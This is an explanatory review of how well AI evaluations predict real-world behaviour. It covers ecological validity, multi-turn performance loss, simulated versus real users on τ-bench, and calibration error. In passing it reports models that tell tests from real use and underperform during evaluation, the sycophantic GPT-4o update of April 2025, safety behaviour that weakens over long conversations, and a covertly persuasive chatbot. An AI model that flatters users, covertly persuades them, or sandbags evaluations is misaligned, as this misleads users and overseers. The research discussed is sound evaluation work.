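# Do AI evaluations predict behaviour with real users, incentives, adversaries and institutions?

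## What does it mean for an AI test to resemble real use?

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do and how it tends to behave. Developers, government institutes and independent laboratories run evaluations before a model's release, and the results influence whether the model is released and with what safeguards. Both decisions require inferring from test results how the model will behave in use, because testers choose the test conditions but have much less control over the conditions of use.

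Most of the models discussed here are language models, programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and write text in reply to what a person writes. A language model that also uses software tools, for example to edit files, search the web or change a booking, is called an agent. A model's scaffold is the software around it (its standing instructions, memory, tools and interface). Deployment means releasing a model to real people or organisations and their use of it.

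A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so that anyone can compare one model with another. In the simplest benchmarks, the model answers a question and gets a score. A multi-turn test has several exchanges, each of which depends on the earlier ones. For example, a customer might give the wrong booking number, correct it, and then change her mind about the date. The evaluation environment is everything a model encounters during a test, including the task, the tools, the other party in the conversation and the scoring.

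### Where the term comes from

Psychologists have argued since the 1940s about how far test results apply outside the test, and AI researchers have borrowed their term for the problem, ecological validity. Egon Brunswik, who introduced the term, used it much more narrowly, to describe cues in a person's environment rather than experiments. People can seldom directly observe what they want to know, so they rely on cues. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) gives the example of a judge deciding on bail, who wants to know whether the defendant will abscond and has to rely on cues such as the defendant's age, charge and community ties. Brunswik defined a cue's ecological validity as its correlation with the thing it indicates. If defendants with weak community ties abscond far more often than others, community ties have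 high ecological validity.

Brunswik used a separate term, representative design, for his view of how to run experiments. The usual method was to vary one or two factors and hold everything else constant. Brunswik objected that this separates things that occur together in life and can produce combinations that never occur. He wanted researchers to sample situations as carefully as they already sampled people. In his own study of how well people judge size, as Dhami and colleagues recount, an experimenter accompanied a student on her daily routine over four weeks, stopped her at random moments and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. Brunswik could generalise from the 180 stops to her ordinary surroundings because he had sampled from them.

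The American psychologist Hammond argued in *Representative Design* (1998) that researchers may generalise only to the circumstances they have sampled. He accused his colleagues of a double standard because they would recruit several hundred subjects to generalise about people, then ask all of them to judge the character of one person. The finding applied to many judges but only one person judged. It is easy to repeat this mistake with AI. A laboratory that runs a model ten thousand times on forty tasks gets a very precise score, but only for those forty tasks.

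Over the years, "ecological validity" came to describe experiments rather than cues. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science now defines it as the degree to which a research context is indicative of, or generalises to, real-world environments. Hammond regarded this change as a corruption that erased Brunswik's original meaning and confused it with representative design. He also objected that it let researchers defend a study by saying its conditions somehow resembled the "real world", which he called "an absurd concept". He thought there were only particular circumstances, and that anyone who wants to generalise to them has to name the variables that would change the result if the experiment left them out. In *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) found that psychologists applied the term to stimuli, tasks, settings, methods and data, usually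 without saying how they had judged it. They advised researchers to specify the context they are interested in instead of appealing to real life in general.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry makes the fair reply that ideas evolve and a word may take on a wider meaning without harm. Hammond has lost the argument over the word anyway, but his demand for specifics is worth keeping. So from here on, ecological validity means how far a test setting resembles the real setting in the respects that affect the result. In a test with an invented airline, for example, the result probably depends on whether customers leave out half of what the agent needs to know, but probably not on whether the airline's name is plausible.

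### Four kinds of validity, and why looking real is not enough

Suppose an airline wants an agent to handle booking changes. Before launch, its engineers test the agent on 200 invented cases in which a second language model plays the customer, much as in τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The agent gets 90% right.

Construct validity concerns whether that 90% measures what it is supposed to measure, which here is the ability to apply the airline's rules. If most of the 200 cases call for a refusal, an agent that refuses everyone will score well without understanding any of the rules. External validity concerns whether the result holds in other circumstances, such as for other customers, at other airlines or under next year's fares. Ecological validity is narrower. It concerns whether the test resembles the airline's own service desk in the ways that matter, for example by including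 callers who get angry, ask for two things at once and hang up, as real callers do.

Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts a measured outcome outside the test. Establishing it requires data on that outcome, which inspecting the test can't provide. The airline could score six candidate agents, put all six to work, and see whether the ones with higher scores left fewer bookings for staff to correct.

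Neuropsychologists test memory and attention in a clinic to learn how a patient will cope at home, so they have long had to distinguish a test's resemblance to everyday life from its ability to predict behaviour there. *Utilizing Technology to Enhance the Ecological Validity of Cognitive and Functional Assessments*, a review of such tests for people with schizophrenia, uses the term verisimilitude for a test's likeness to everyday demands, which is assessed by judgement rather than by any empirical indicator. Whether the scores track what patients do at home is a separate question that requires data from their homes.

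So a test can look artificial and still predict well. Reading an eye chart is unlike driving, but it predicts fairly well whether a driver can read a road sign, because both tasks depend on sharpness of vision. If most of the airline agent's errors come from not knowing the fare rules, a written quiz on those rules could predict them better than a simulated phone call. Sometimes an artificial setting is the right one. Holleman and colleagues cite the developmental psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who thought a laboratory room was suitable for studying how children react to a strange situation, but much less suitable for studying how they behave at home.

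It is probably more tempting to make the opposite mistake and build a test that looks realistic but lacks the one feature that makes the job hard. A simulated call can have background noise, slang and a convincing surname, and still mislead the airline if the simulated customer always explains the whole problem in the first sentence.

### The model, its scaffold and its setting

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, have tried to pin down what a test leaves out. Alignment, in their title, is roughly the degree to which a system behaves as people intend. They write the behaviour of a deployed system as

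B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model itself (the numerical weights that training produced), S is the scaffold, and C is the context: who the users are, what they are doing and who oversees the system. A test of M alone cannot determine B unless S and C stay fixed or make no difference.

They illustrate this with two clinical systems that share one model. System A passes each query straight to the model and returns its first reply. System B has a scaffold that makes the model ask about the patient's history, current medication and allergies before it recommends anything. When a user asks both systems the same question about a drug interaction, System A answers it as asked, while System B lists the patient information it still needs and makes no recommendation until it has it. System B is much more careful, but no test of the weights can show this because both systems have the same weights.

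The logic is hard to dispute, but how much it matters depends on how far real scaffolds and contexts change behaviour. To test this, the team ran a small experiment, giving 15 prompts from medicine, law and technology to three models under four sets of instructions, for a total of 180 transcripts. Two raters, who did not know which instructions had produced each transcript, scored each reply from 0 to 2 on how much it helped the user check the answer. On the prompts that left out needed information, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.42 with plain instructions and 2.00 with instructions to state its confidence, its assumptions and ways to verify the answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much older model, averaged 0.33 under all four sets. Meta's Llama 4 Scout did best with the plain instructions, averaging 1.25, and fell to 0.50 with the instructions meant to help.

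These averages come from 12 transcripts each, and Claude's jump partly reflects how well it follows instructions, since the instructions asked for roughly what the raters were looking for. Even so, the top model changed from Llama under the plain instructions to Claude under the verification instructions. A company that picked its model from the plain test and then added the verification instructions could have picked the wrong one.

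The team's remedy is to match each claim to the level of its evidence, and they distinguish four levels. Model-level evidence concerns what training has put into the model. Response-level evidence concerns its outputs to fixed inputs, such as whether an answer is true or which of two answers people prefer. Interaction-level evidence concerns its conduct over a conversation, including whether it asks when a request is unclear, keeps track of what the user has told it and helps to repair misunderstandings. Deployment-level evidence concerns the whole system in use within an organisation, under that organisation's rules and oversight. They argue that most benchmark results are response-level evidence, while the claims people base on them are about deployment.

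Vishwarupe and colleagues add that evidence from one level gives "only an upper bound" for claims at the levels above it. If this means that a deployed system can only do worse than its model did in tests, it is hard to reconcile with their own experiment, in which changing the instructions raised Claude's score nearly fivefold. A test of the bare model can understate or overstate what a deployed system will do.

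### What 16 benchmarks measure

To find out what current tests cover, the same team had two outside coders read the papers and documentation for 16 benchmarks. They scored each benchmark on eight properties of interaction and deployment, from 0 (absent) to 2 (explicitly measured). The coders agreed on 120 of the 128 scores. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.87.

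None of the 16 benchmarks received any credit for measuring whether a reply helps the user verify it. Only τ-bench received even partial credit for measuring the user's control over how the model goes about a task. Four of the benchmarks focus on interaction, but on different parts of it. CURATe tests whether a model remembers safety-critical facts about its user, Rifts tests whether it asks for clarification, τ-bench tests whether it follows an organisation's policies while using tools, and Common Ground examines how a person and a model repair misunderstandings in a joint puzzle. Even together, a model's results on these four would not give a single picture of how it handles people.

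Benchmarks built from real users' prompts can still leave out the interaction with those users. Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from people who chat with models and compare them, earned partial credit on four of the eight properties. Arena-Hard, which consists of prompts filtered from Chatbot Arena, earned partial credit on one. The missing interaction is clearer in WildBench, which takes 1,024 tasks from more than a million logs of real people talking to chatbots. Some tasks include a history of several turns, but the scoring applies a checklist to a single reply, so the user who wrote the prompt cannot misread the new answer, push back or ask a follow-up.

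The audit shows a gap in coverage. It does not compare any benchmark score with an outcome in deployment, so it cannot show how well the 16 benchmarks predict such outcomes. A benchmark that ignores verification might still predict well in a setting where users never check anything. The zero for verification depends on a strict reading. One coder gave partial credit to HELM, a broad suite of tests, for its explanation metrics, but the team settled on zero because those metrics serve researchers rather than users. The eight properties come from research on how people work with computers, and Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that a list from another field would produce a different audit.

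They also concede that tests of the model alone are useful for what they measure, such as whether a model answers short factual questions truthfully. These tests are repeatable and easier to compare across laboratories than conversations with real users. They are more critical of the view that companies already learn all they need from watching their products. Clicks, retention and completed tasks show whether a deployer is getting what it wants, but a user who cannot spot a wrong answer may be just as likely to click and return. They ask only that researchers report the scaffold and the context along with the score, and write "not measured" where they measured nothing.

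### The evaluation gap

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, states the problem most broadly. It uses the term "evaluation gap" to mean that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

Bengio and colleagues attribute the gap between tests and real use partly to construct validity, since models can reach the right option in a multiple-choice test by a shortcut. Another reason is that no set of tests can anticipate every use. Some models also distinguish a test from real use, which undermines the comparison. They write that tests often seem to overstate how useful a system will be in practice, but they also report experiments in which models performed below their abilities during evaluation, in which case a test would understate what a model can do.

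Two of the cited studies show how uneven the evidence is. In one, researchers trained language models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. This is good evidence that the benchmarks missed something, but weaker evidence that only deployment could have revealed it, since the researchers found it in a study. In the other, medical models with strong benchmark results still produced some unsafe or ambiguous replies in more than 300,000 real interactions. Almost any system would produce some bad replies in that many conversations. To show that the benchmark failed to predict them, one would need to compare the number of bad replies with the number expected from its scores.

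## What do single-prompt tests miss about long conversations and repeated use?

People often talk to a chatbot for many turns and come back the next day, while most benchmarks score one reply to one message. To get closer to real use, testers can either write the user's later messages in advance or have a person or another model respond to each reply.

Scripted conversations go wrong as soon as the model does something the scriptwriter did not expect. Suppose an airline tests its booking agent with three prewritten customer messages. The first says that the customer has to move her flight to Boston. The scriptwriter expected the agent to ask for the new date and then suggest a flight, so the second message is "The 14th, please" and the third is "Yes, book that one". If the agent instead asks whether she is changing her own ticket or somebody else's, the next message is still "The 14th, please".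 The agent asks again and gets "Yes, book that one", although it has not offered a flight. The test may then pass an agent that books an arbitrary flight and fail one that asks what she means.

A live customer would have answered the question. But a script sends every model the same messages, so a difference between two models cannot come from their users. A live partner says different things each time, so testers need many runs. If the partner is simulated, the results also depend on how closely it behaves like a real user.

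### The same task, one piece at a time

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) used a live partner to measure how much worse models perform when a user explains a task gradually. It split about 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces called shards. One instruction is a school maths problem that asks how long a boy named Jay needs to collect 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds the other details over the next few turns, with the melting last. The right answer is five hours, because 8 of the 20 snowballs Jay makes each hour melt. A model that answers before it learns about the melting will probably answer three hours.

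GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simulated the user. At each turn, it saw all the pieces and the conversation so far, picked the piece that fitted best and reworded it. If the tested model asked how many snowballs Jay needed, the simulated user could tell it. The conversation ended when the model gave a right answer or the user had no pieces left. Laban and colleagues note in the 2026 version of the paper that this scoring favours the conversations, because a model could make several attempts and get credit for the best one.

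Splitting an instruction might also garble it, so the team tested the models with all the pieces at once, in a bulleted list. Scores on the lists averaged 95.1% of scores on the original instructions. When the models received the pieces over a conversation, all 15 did worse on every task they attempted, and scores fell by an average of 39% relative to the complete instructions. The rewording therefore explains little of the fall. GPT-4.1, one of the best models in the study, went from 97% to 73% on writing Python functions and from 93% to 46% on database queries.

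The team ran each instruction ten times in each format and split the loss into two parts:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude is roughly how well a model does on a good run, and unreliability is the difference in performance between a good run and a bad one. Aptitude was 16% lower on average in the conversations than with the complete instructions, while unreliability was 112% higher. For the same instruction, the scores of good and bad conversations differed by about 50 points.

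This split is less informative than it looks because each run on four of the six tasks scores either 0 or 100. A model that succeeds in all ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 0. If it then succeeds in only six of ten, its aptitude is still 100, but its unreliability rises to 100. So most of any partial loss on these tasks will count as lost reliability. The result still matters because it means that the models could often solve the task in conversation, and that testers can learn little from a single run about whether they will.

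Laban and colleagues attributed the drop to models' tendency to offer a full solution too early, fill the gaps with guesses, and keep those guesses after the user supplied the facts. Simple remedies recovered only part of the loss. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93.0 when it received the complete instruction at once and 59.1 when it received it over a conversation. Repeating everything the user had said so far at every turn raised the conversation score to 65.3. Repeating it all once at the end raised it to 76.6, but in real use nobody knows in advance which turn will be the last.

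Laban and colleagues describe the experiment as a stress test rather than a measurement of natural dialogue. They think losses with real people are probably larger, because real people misunderstand terms, give up, or never supply the missing detail. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and other differences could make the losses smaller. A person may put most of the request in the first message or explain what is wrong with an answer, while the simulated user could only give the next piece of the request.

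### Do newer models still get lost?

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, so its scores are out of date. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, using the same six kinds of task. The average fall was 33%, down from 39%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python.

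*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar comparison in September with 627 instructions and five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.137 lower in conversation than with the complete instruction, xAI's Grok 4.5 scored 0.164 lower, and the much older GPT-4o scored 0.193 lower. (These are absolute differences, so they can't be compared directly with the 39%.) Newer models lose less, but still a good deal. Grok had the highest score on complete instructions but not the smallest loss, so a buyer who chose by the single-prompt ranking would not necessarily get the model whose score falls least in conversation. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) describes the same problem in systems that search documents before answering, where the search method with the best single-prompt results had the largest absolute fall.

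A model's own earlier replies are an obvious possible cause of its errors in long conversations. Li and colleagues took finished conversations, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had it write the final answer again. The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, but on the pass/fail tasks, 51% of the failures became passes and 15% of the passes became failures. Scores improved on tasks that involved calling software functions but fell on coding tasks. Some of the harm may come from the method, which keeps the user's messages fixed, like the script that causes problems for the booking agent. The user may therefore be answering a question that is no longer in the conversation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't account for how users would adjust.

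Conversation length by itself affects reliability less than one might expect. *Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Myung, 2026) compared direct requests with the same kinds of request inside longer, pre-written dialogues. When a user asked at the start for answers of at most five sentences and then chatted about other things, GPT-4o's success at keeping to the limit fell from 96% to 63%. Its success at choosing the right tool only fell from 100% to 99%. Across all nine models, accuracy at choosing a tool was 76% in dialogues of 6 turns and 75% in dialogues of 15. The number of available tools had a larger effect, with accuracy at 98% for two tools and 64% for five. Tests that only pad a conversation with small talk may therefore miss what makes choosing a tool difficult.

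Other tests also show scores falling early rather than steadily. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups, and every model lost more at the first follow-up than at the second. *ToolTurns* warns against attributing this drop to conversation itself, because the model that did the scoring could not see tool results from earlier requests. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses real patients' questions, and GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. Follow-up questions may be harder than opening ones. Laban's design avoids this problem by keeping the task the same in both formats.

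Some failures occur only over several turns, so single-prompt tests cannot detect them. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models on 542 programming tasks in which the user's requirements changed over eight turns. In 40 to 73% of tasks, depending on the model, the code lost some behaviour that had been correct earlier, and later turns rarely restored it.

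Developers can train away much of this weakness. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models to wait for the whole request, then answer as they would have answered a complete instruction. The score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, rose from 44.7% to 71.7% on instructions split across messages. The test does not cover users who change their minds, because each message only adds to the request.

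### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

All these tasks have answers that a program or another model can score. Testing how a model treats users is harder, partly because testers have to think of a problem before they can test for it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it did too much to please users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) frankly explains how the problem got through testing.

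The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on prepared data without users, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who got the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy either. OpenAI released the update because of the good test results, despite the testers' unease.

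OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. The new model flattered users. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

I don't think only long use could have revealed the sycophancy in GPT-4o, although OpenAI's first statement about it gives that impression. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

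A single-prompt test for sycophancy might well have caught the behaviour, because it was plain within two days and a model can flatter in a single reply. The A/B test is more instructive because it used real conversations with real users but measured whether they liked the model, and a flattering model does well on that measure.

### Harms that build up over a conversation

ChatGPT's safeguards provide better evidence of trouble in long conversations. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training may weaken as a conversation grows, according to the news report *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that breaks its own rules. A test that scores only the reply to the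 first message would record a pass. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced updates that help the model detect signs of risk that emerge gradually.

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, looked for such failures with simulated users. They created 30 users by combining five psychological vulnerabilities, such as mania and depression, with six aims, such as seeking reassurance or help with something risky. A model played these users in 810 conversations of up to ten turns with nine chatbots. Another model scored the chatbots' behaviour, and its ratings agreed with individual clinicians' ratings slightly better than the clinicians' ratings agreed with one another.

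Concerning behaviour increased as the conversations went on. The test's design explains some of this increase, because the simulated user had instructions to provoke a failure and could stop once it had one, so many conversations would end at their worst point. But some conversations stayed safe throughout, and in others the chatbot got worse and then recovered. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok.

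*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models for behaviour that encourages unhealthy attachment, such as flattery or claims to have human experiences. It scored replies to opening messages, many of them reworded from real ones, and replies to later messages in 229 real ChatGPT conversations. Models showed the behaviour more often in the later turns. But the team had picked those conversations because ChatGPT's first reply was free of the behaviour and a later one was not, so the increase does not show how often ordinary conversations deteriorate. The opening messages were still a fairly good guide for choosing between models, since the ranking was broadly similar in both parts and Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rates in each.

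These studies score what the chatbot writes. In *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that this is insufficient when the harm lies in the effect on the user. They imagine a student who talks to an AI companion every day for months. Each reply might pass a safety test while the student slowly comes to depend on the companion for decisions. To detect this, they say, researchers have to measure how the beliefs, feelings and actions of different kinds of users change. Asking people to rate isolated replies would not detect it, because their behaviour has no chance to change.

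Simulated conversations can still be useful if researchers check the results against people. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) used simulated users to test for 14 behaviours that make a model seem human. Most of these behaviours first appeared only after several turns. The team then ran an interactive study with 1,101 people and found that the measured behaviours predicted how human-like participants thought the model was. This is evidence of predictive validity for people's impressions of the model, but not for any later dependence on it.

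### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

Ibrahim and colleagues expect small effects to compound over repeated use. They may, but *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes a case where they did not. The researchers built a chatbot and paid people to use it for four weeks so that they would get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these people to three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds about the same policy.

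Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 and 21 percentage points respectively, and the smaller shift was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Both results come from survey answers, which, unlike donations, cost people no money.

The main obstacle was getting the argument into the conversation at all. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter it, but after five weeks only a third had. They added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, and by the end 40% had still never seen a mention of basic income. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who met at least one of the intended arguments by 51 percentage points, which allows a rough estimate of the effect on those it reached:

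0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is still only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect, so rarity cannot be the whole explanation. The covert arguments were also brief, with a median of 54 words naming the policy in a conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Timing may matter too, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some people in the covert group had last seen an argument weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations offered an opening for the topic in the final 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099, though Velez and colleagues caution that this comparison does not establish a cause.

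Seven weekly surveys found no detectable shift and no clear upward trend, so the effect did not appear to build up. The researchers also used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings to persuade them. The top third met more than twice as many persuasive arguments as the bottom third but were no more persuaded. But even the top third averaged fewer than two conversations with such arguments, so the trial cannot rule out that the effect would build up with much more exposure.

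A company could make its chatbot push harder, but even with mild persuasion, the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Still, Velez and colleagues deliberately gave their chatbot restrained instructions and did not train it to persuade, so a determined company might be more persuasive. They chose a policy on which few people have firm views, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive issues.

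The 21-point result is a reasonable estimate of what happens when someone argues with a persuasive chatbot. Forecasting the effect on a whole population of users also requires knowing how often such arguments happen. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting.

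## Do simulated users behave like real ones?

In many of the conversations in the previous section, a language model played the user because recruiting people is slow and expensive. A simulated user can take the same request to fifty agents in an afternoon, but it is only a useful substitute if agents that do well with simulated users also do well with real ones. In early 2026, two teams tested this by giving people and simulators the same tasks from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark.

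### How a τ-bench task works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) contains 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In one of the shop tasks, a language model plays a customer called Mei Davis. Its instructions, which the agent being tested never sees, are to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the agent can do only one, Mei wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The instructions add that she is "in debt and sad today, but very brief".

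The agent has a written policy and 15 software tools, seven of which change the shop's records. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so Mei can't have both. The agent has to find her order, work out that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, tell her both figures, and process the bottle's return once she agrees.

When the conversation ends, a program scores it:

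r = r_action × r_output

Here r_action is 1 if the shop's database shows that the agent returned the bottle, refunded the right credit card and changed nothing else. r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain "54.04" and "41.64". The agent fails if either score is 0.

This check is fast and needs no human judge, but Yao and colleagues concede that an agent might pass it without following the policy, for example by making the return before Mei has confirmed it. The check also requires every task to have exactly one right outcome, so the researchers ran the tasks repeatedly and rewrote any instructions that proved ambiguous, which nobody does for real customers' requests.

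Simulated customers make it easy to repeat a task with slightly different wording each time, so testers can see whether an agent succeeds consistently. Yao and colleagues measure this with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was only about 25%.

### The same tasks with 451 people

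Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people in the United States play the customers in all 165 tasks. Three people and 31 simulators attempted each task, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, and succeeded in 77.8% of its conversations with the easiest one.

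Zhou and colleagues attribute this to four differences in behaviour. One is style. People used three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o, and GPT-4o was polite about three times as often. Another is that simulators tended to give more information at once. In one return task, the agent asked for a name and postcode, and the participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". Later he was not sure which order he meant, and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o played the same customer in complete sentences and finished in three turns.

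Simulators also differed from people in how often they expressed doubt. GPT-4o hedged in 14.6% of its messages, twice as often as people did, while UserLM-8b, a model trained to imitate users, seldom hedged. People whose conversations went badly tended to complain or bluntly repeat themselves, whereas GPT-4o more often apologised and suggested something else. The evidence for this last difference is the weakest, because the team counted words that signal these reactions in all messages, not just those that followed a mistake by the agent.

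More capable models do not necessarily simulate customers more realistically. The team combined six measures of how closely simulators resemble people into an index from 0 to 100. Groups of human participants scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

The participants were role-playing too. Someone playing Mei Davis is not in debt and loses nothing if the refund goes to the wrong card. The team also used GPT-5 to discard conversations in which participants had not played their part properly, which probably removed some of the most careless participants. Real customers may therefore be harder to serve, although they may also be more careful because the money is theirs.

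### Do customers agree with the score?

After each conversation, participants said whether the agent had completed their task. Their answers often disagreed with τ-bench's automatic check. Participants reported success in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures, and reported failure or only partial success in 33% of those it marked as passes. They were therefore no more likely to report success when the agent had passed the check than when it had failed.

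The participants could still be wrong, because a customer can't see the shop's database and may leave happy even though the agent refunded the wrong card. But the check gives the same score for completing a request as for correctly refusing one, and it ignores how much effort the customer had to make. A shop would want to know both whether its records are correct and whether its customers would come back, and it can't infer either from the other.

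Asking a language model what the customer would have thought doesn't help much. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations, it overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the length of the scale. It also gave much higher ratings than the participants did for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ratings for whether the agent had completed the task.

### Calibration error

Comparing overall success rates can hide errors, because a simulator that is too easy on some tasks and too hard on others may come out right on average. Both teams therefore used a measure called calibration error. They sorted the tasks into groups by difficulty, found the gap between simulated and human results in each group, and averaged the gaps, ignoring their direction:

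calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |s_b − h_b|

For each group of tasks b, n_b is the number of tasks, s_b is the agent's success rate with simulated users, and h_b is its success rate with people. N is the total number of tasks across all groups. The following example, with 100 tasks, is invented.

| Difficulty | Tasks | Success with simulator | Success with people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 | 95% | 80% | 15 points |
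| Medium | 40 | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Hard | 20 | 10% | 30% | 20 points |

calibration error = 0.4 × 15 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.2 × 20 = 18 points

Overall, the agent succeeds in 68% of tasks with the simulator and 58% with people, a gap of 10 points. The calibration error is larger because the simulator's underestimate on hard tasks adds to it, while in the overall gap that underestimate cancels part of the overestimate on other tasks.

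A simulator can have a low calibration error without being very lifelike. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a calibration error of 8.1 points, the same as when groups of participants were compared with one another, but it scored only 60.3 on the index of resemblance. GPT-5.1 was more lifelike, scoring 73.5, but its calibration error was 17.2 points. A developer who chose GPT-5.1 because it was more lifelike would have got worse predictions of the agent's success, so ecological and predictive validity need separate checks.

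### Participants in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o as the agent and first varied only the model simulating the customer. Across all 115 shop tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of this difference may be chance, since results varied by around three points between runs with the same simulator. Still, a developer who upgraded the simulator between two tests could easily mistake the higher score for an improvement in the agent.

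The team then gave 18 of the tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 participants in most groups. The American participants were either white speakers of Standard American English (SAE) or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with SAE speakers and 39.4% of those with AAVE speakers, a difference that remained after the team accounted for age, education and experience with AI. The simulator was also a worse substitute for AAVE speakers, with a calibration error of 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 for SAE speakers.

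Among participants aged 18 to 34, the only age group recruited in all four countries, calibration error ranged from 13.0 points for speakers of Standard American English to 18.9 for Indians and for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Success rates did not differ significantly between countries.

One result seems to contradict the finding that simulators make agents look better. On the hardest tasks, which the agent had never completed with a simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. On moderately hard tasks, its success rate was 60% with the simulator and 39.0% with people. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulators underestimate agents on hard tasks and overestimate them on moderate ones.

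The underestimate comes at least partly from how they defined difficulty. They ran each task five times with a simulated customer and called a task hardest if the agent failed every time. The agent's success rate with real people can't be lower than 0%, so any error on these tasks has to be an underestimate. Any error on the easiest tasks, where the agent always succeeded with the simulator, has to be an overestimate for the same reason. Some of the "hardest" tasks were also probably put in that group by chance, and the agent would have done better on them in another five runs with the same simulator. An agent with a 30% chance of success at a task will fail five times in a row about 17% of the time (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17).

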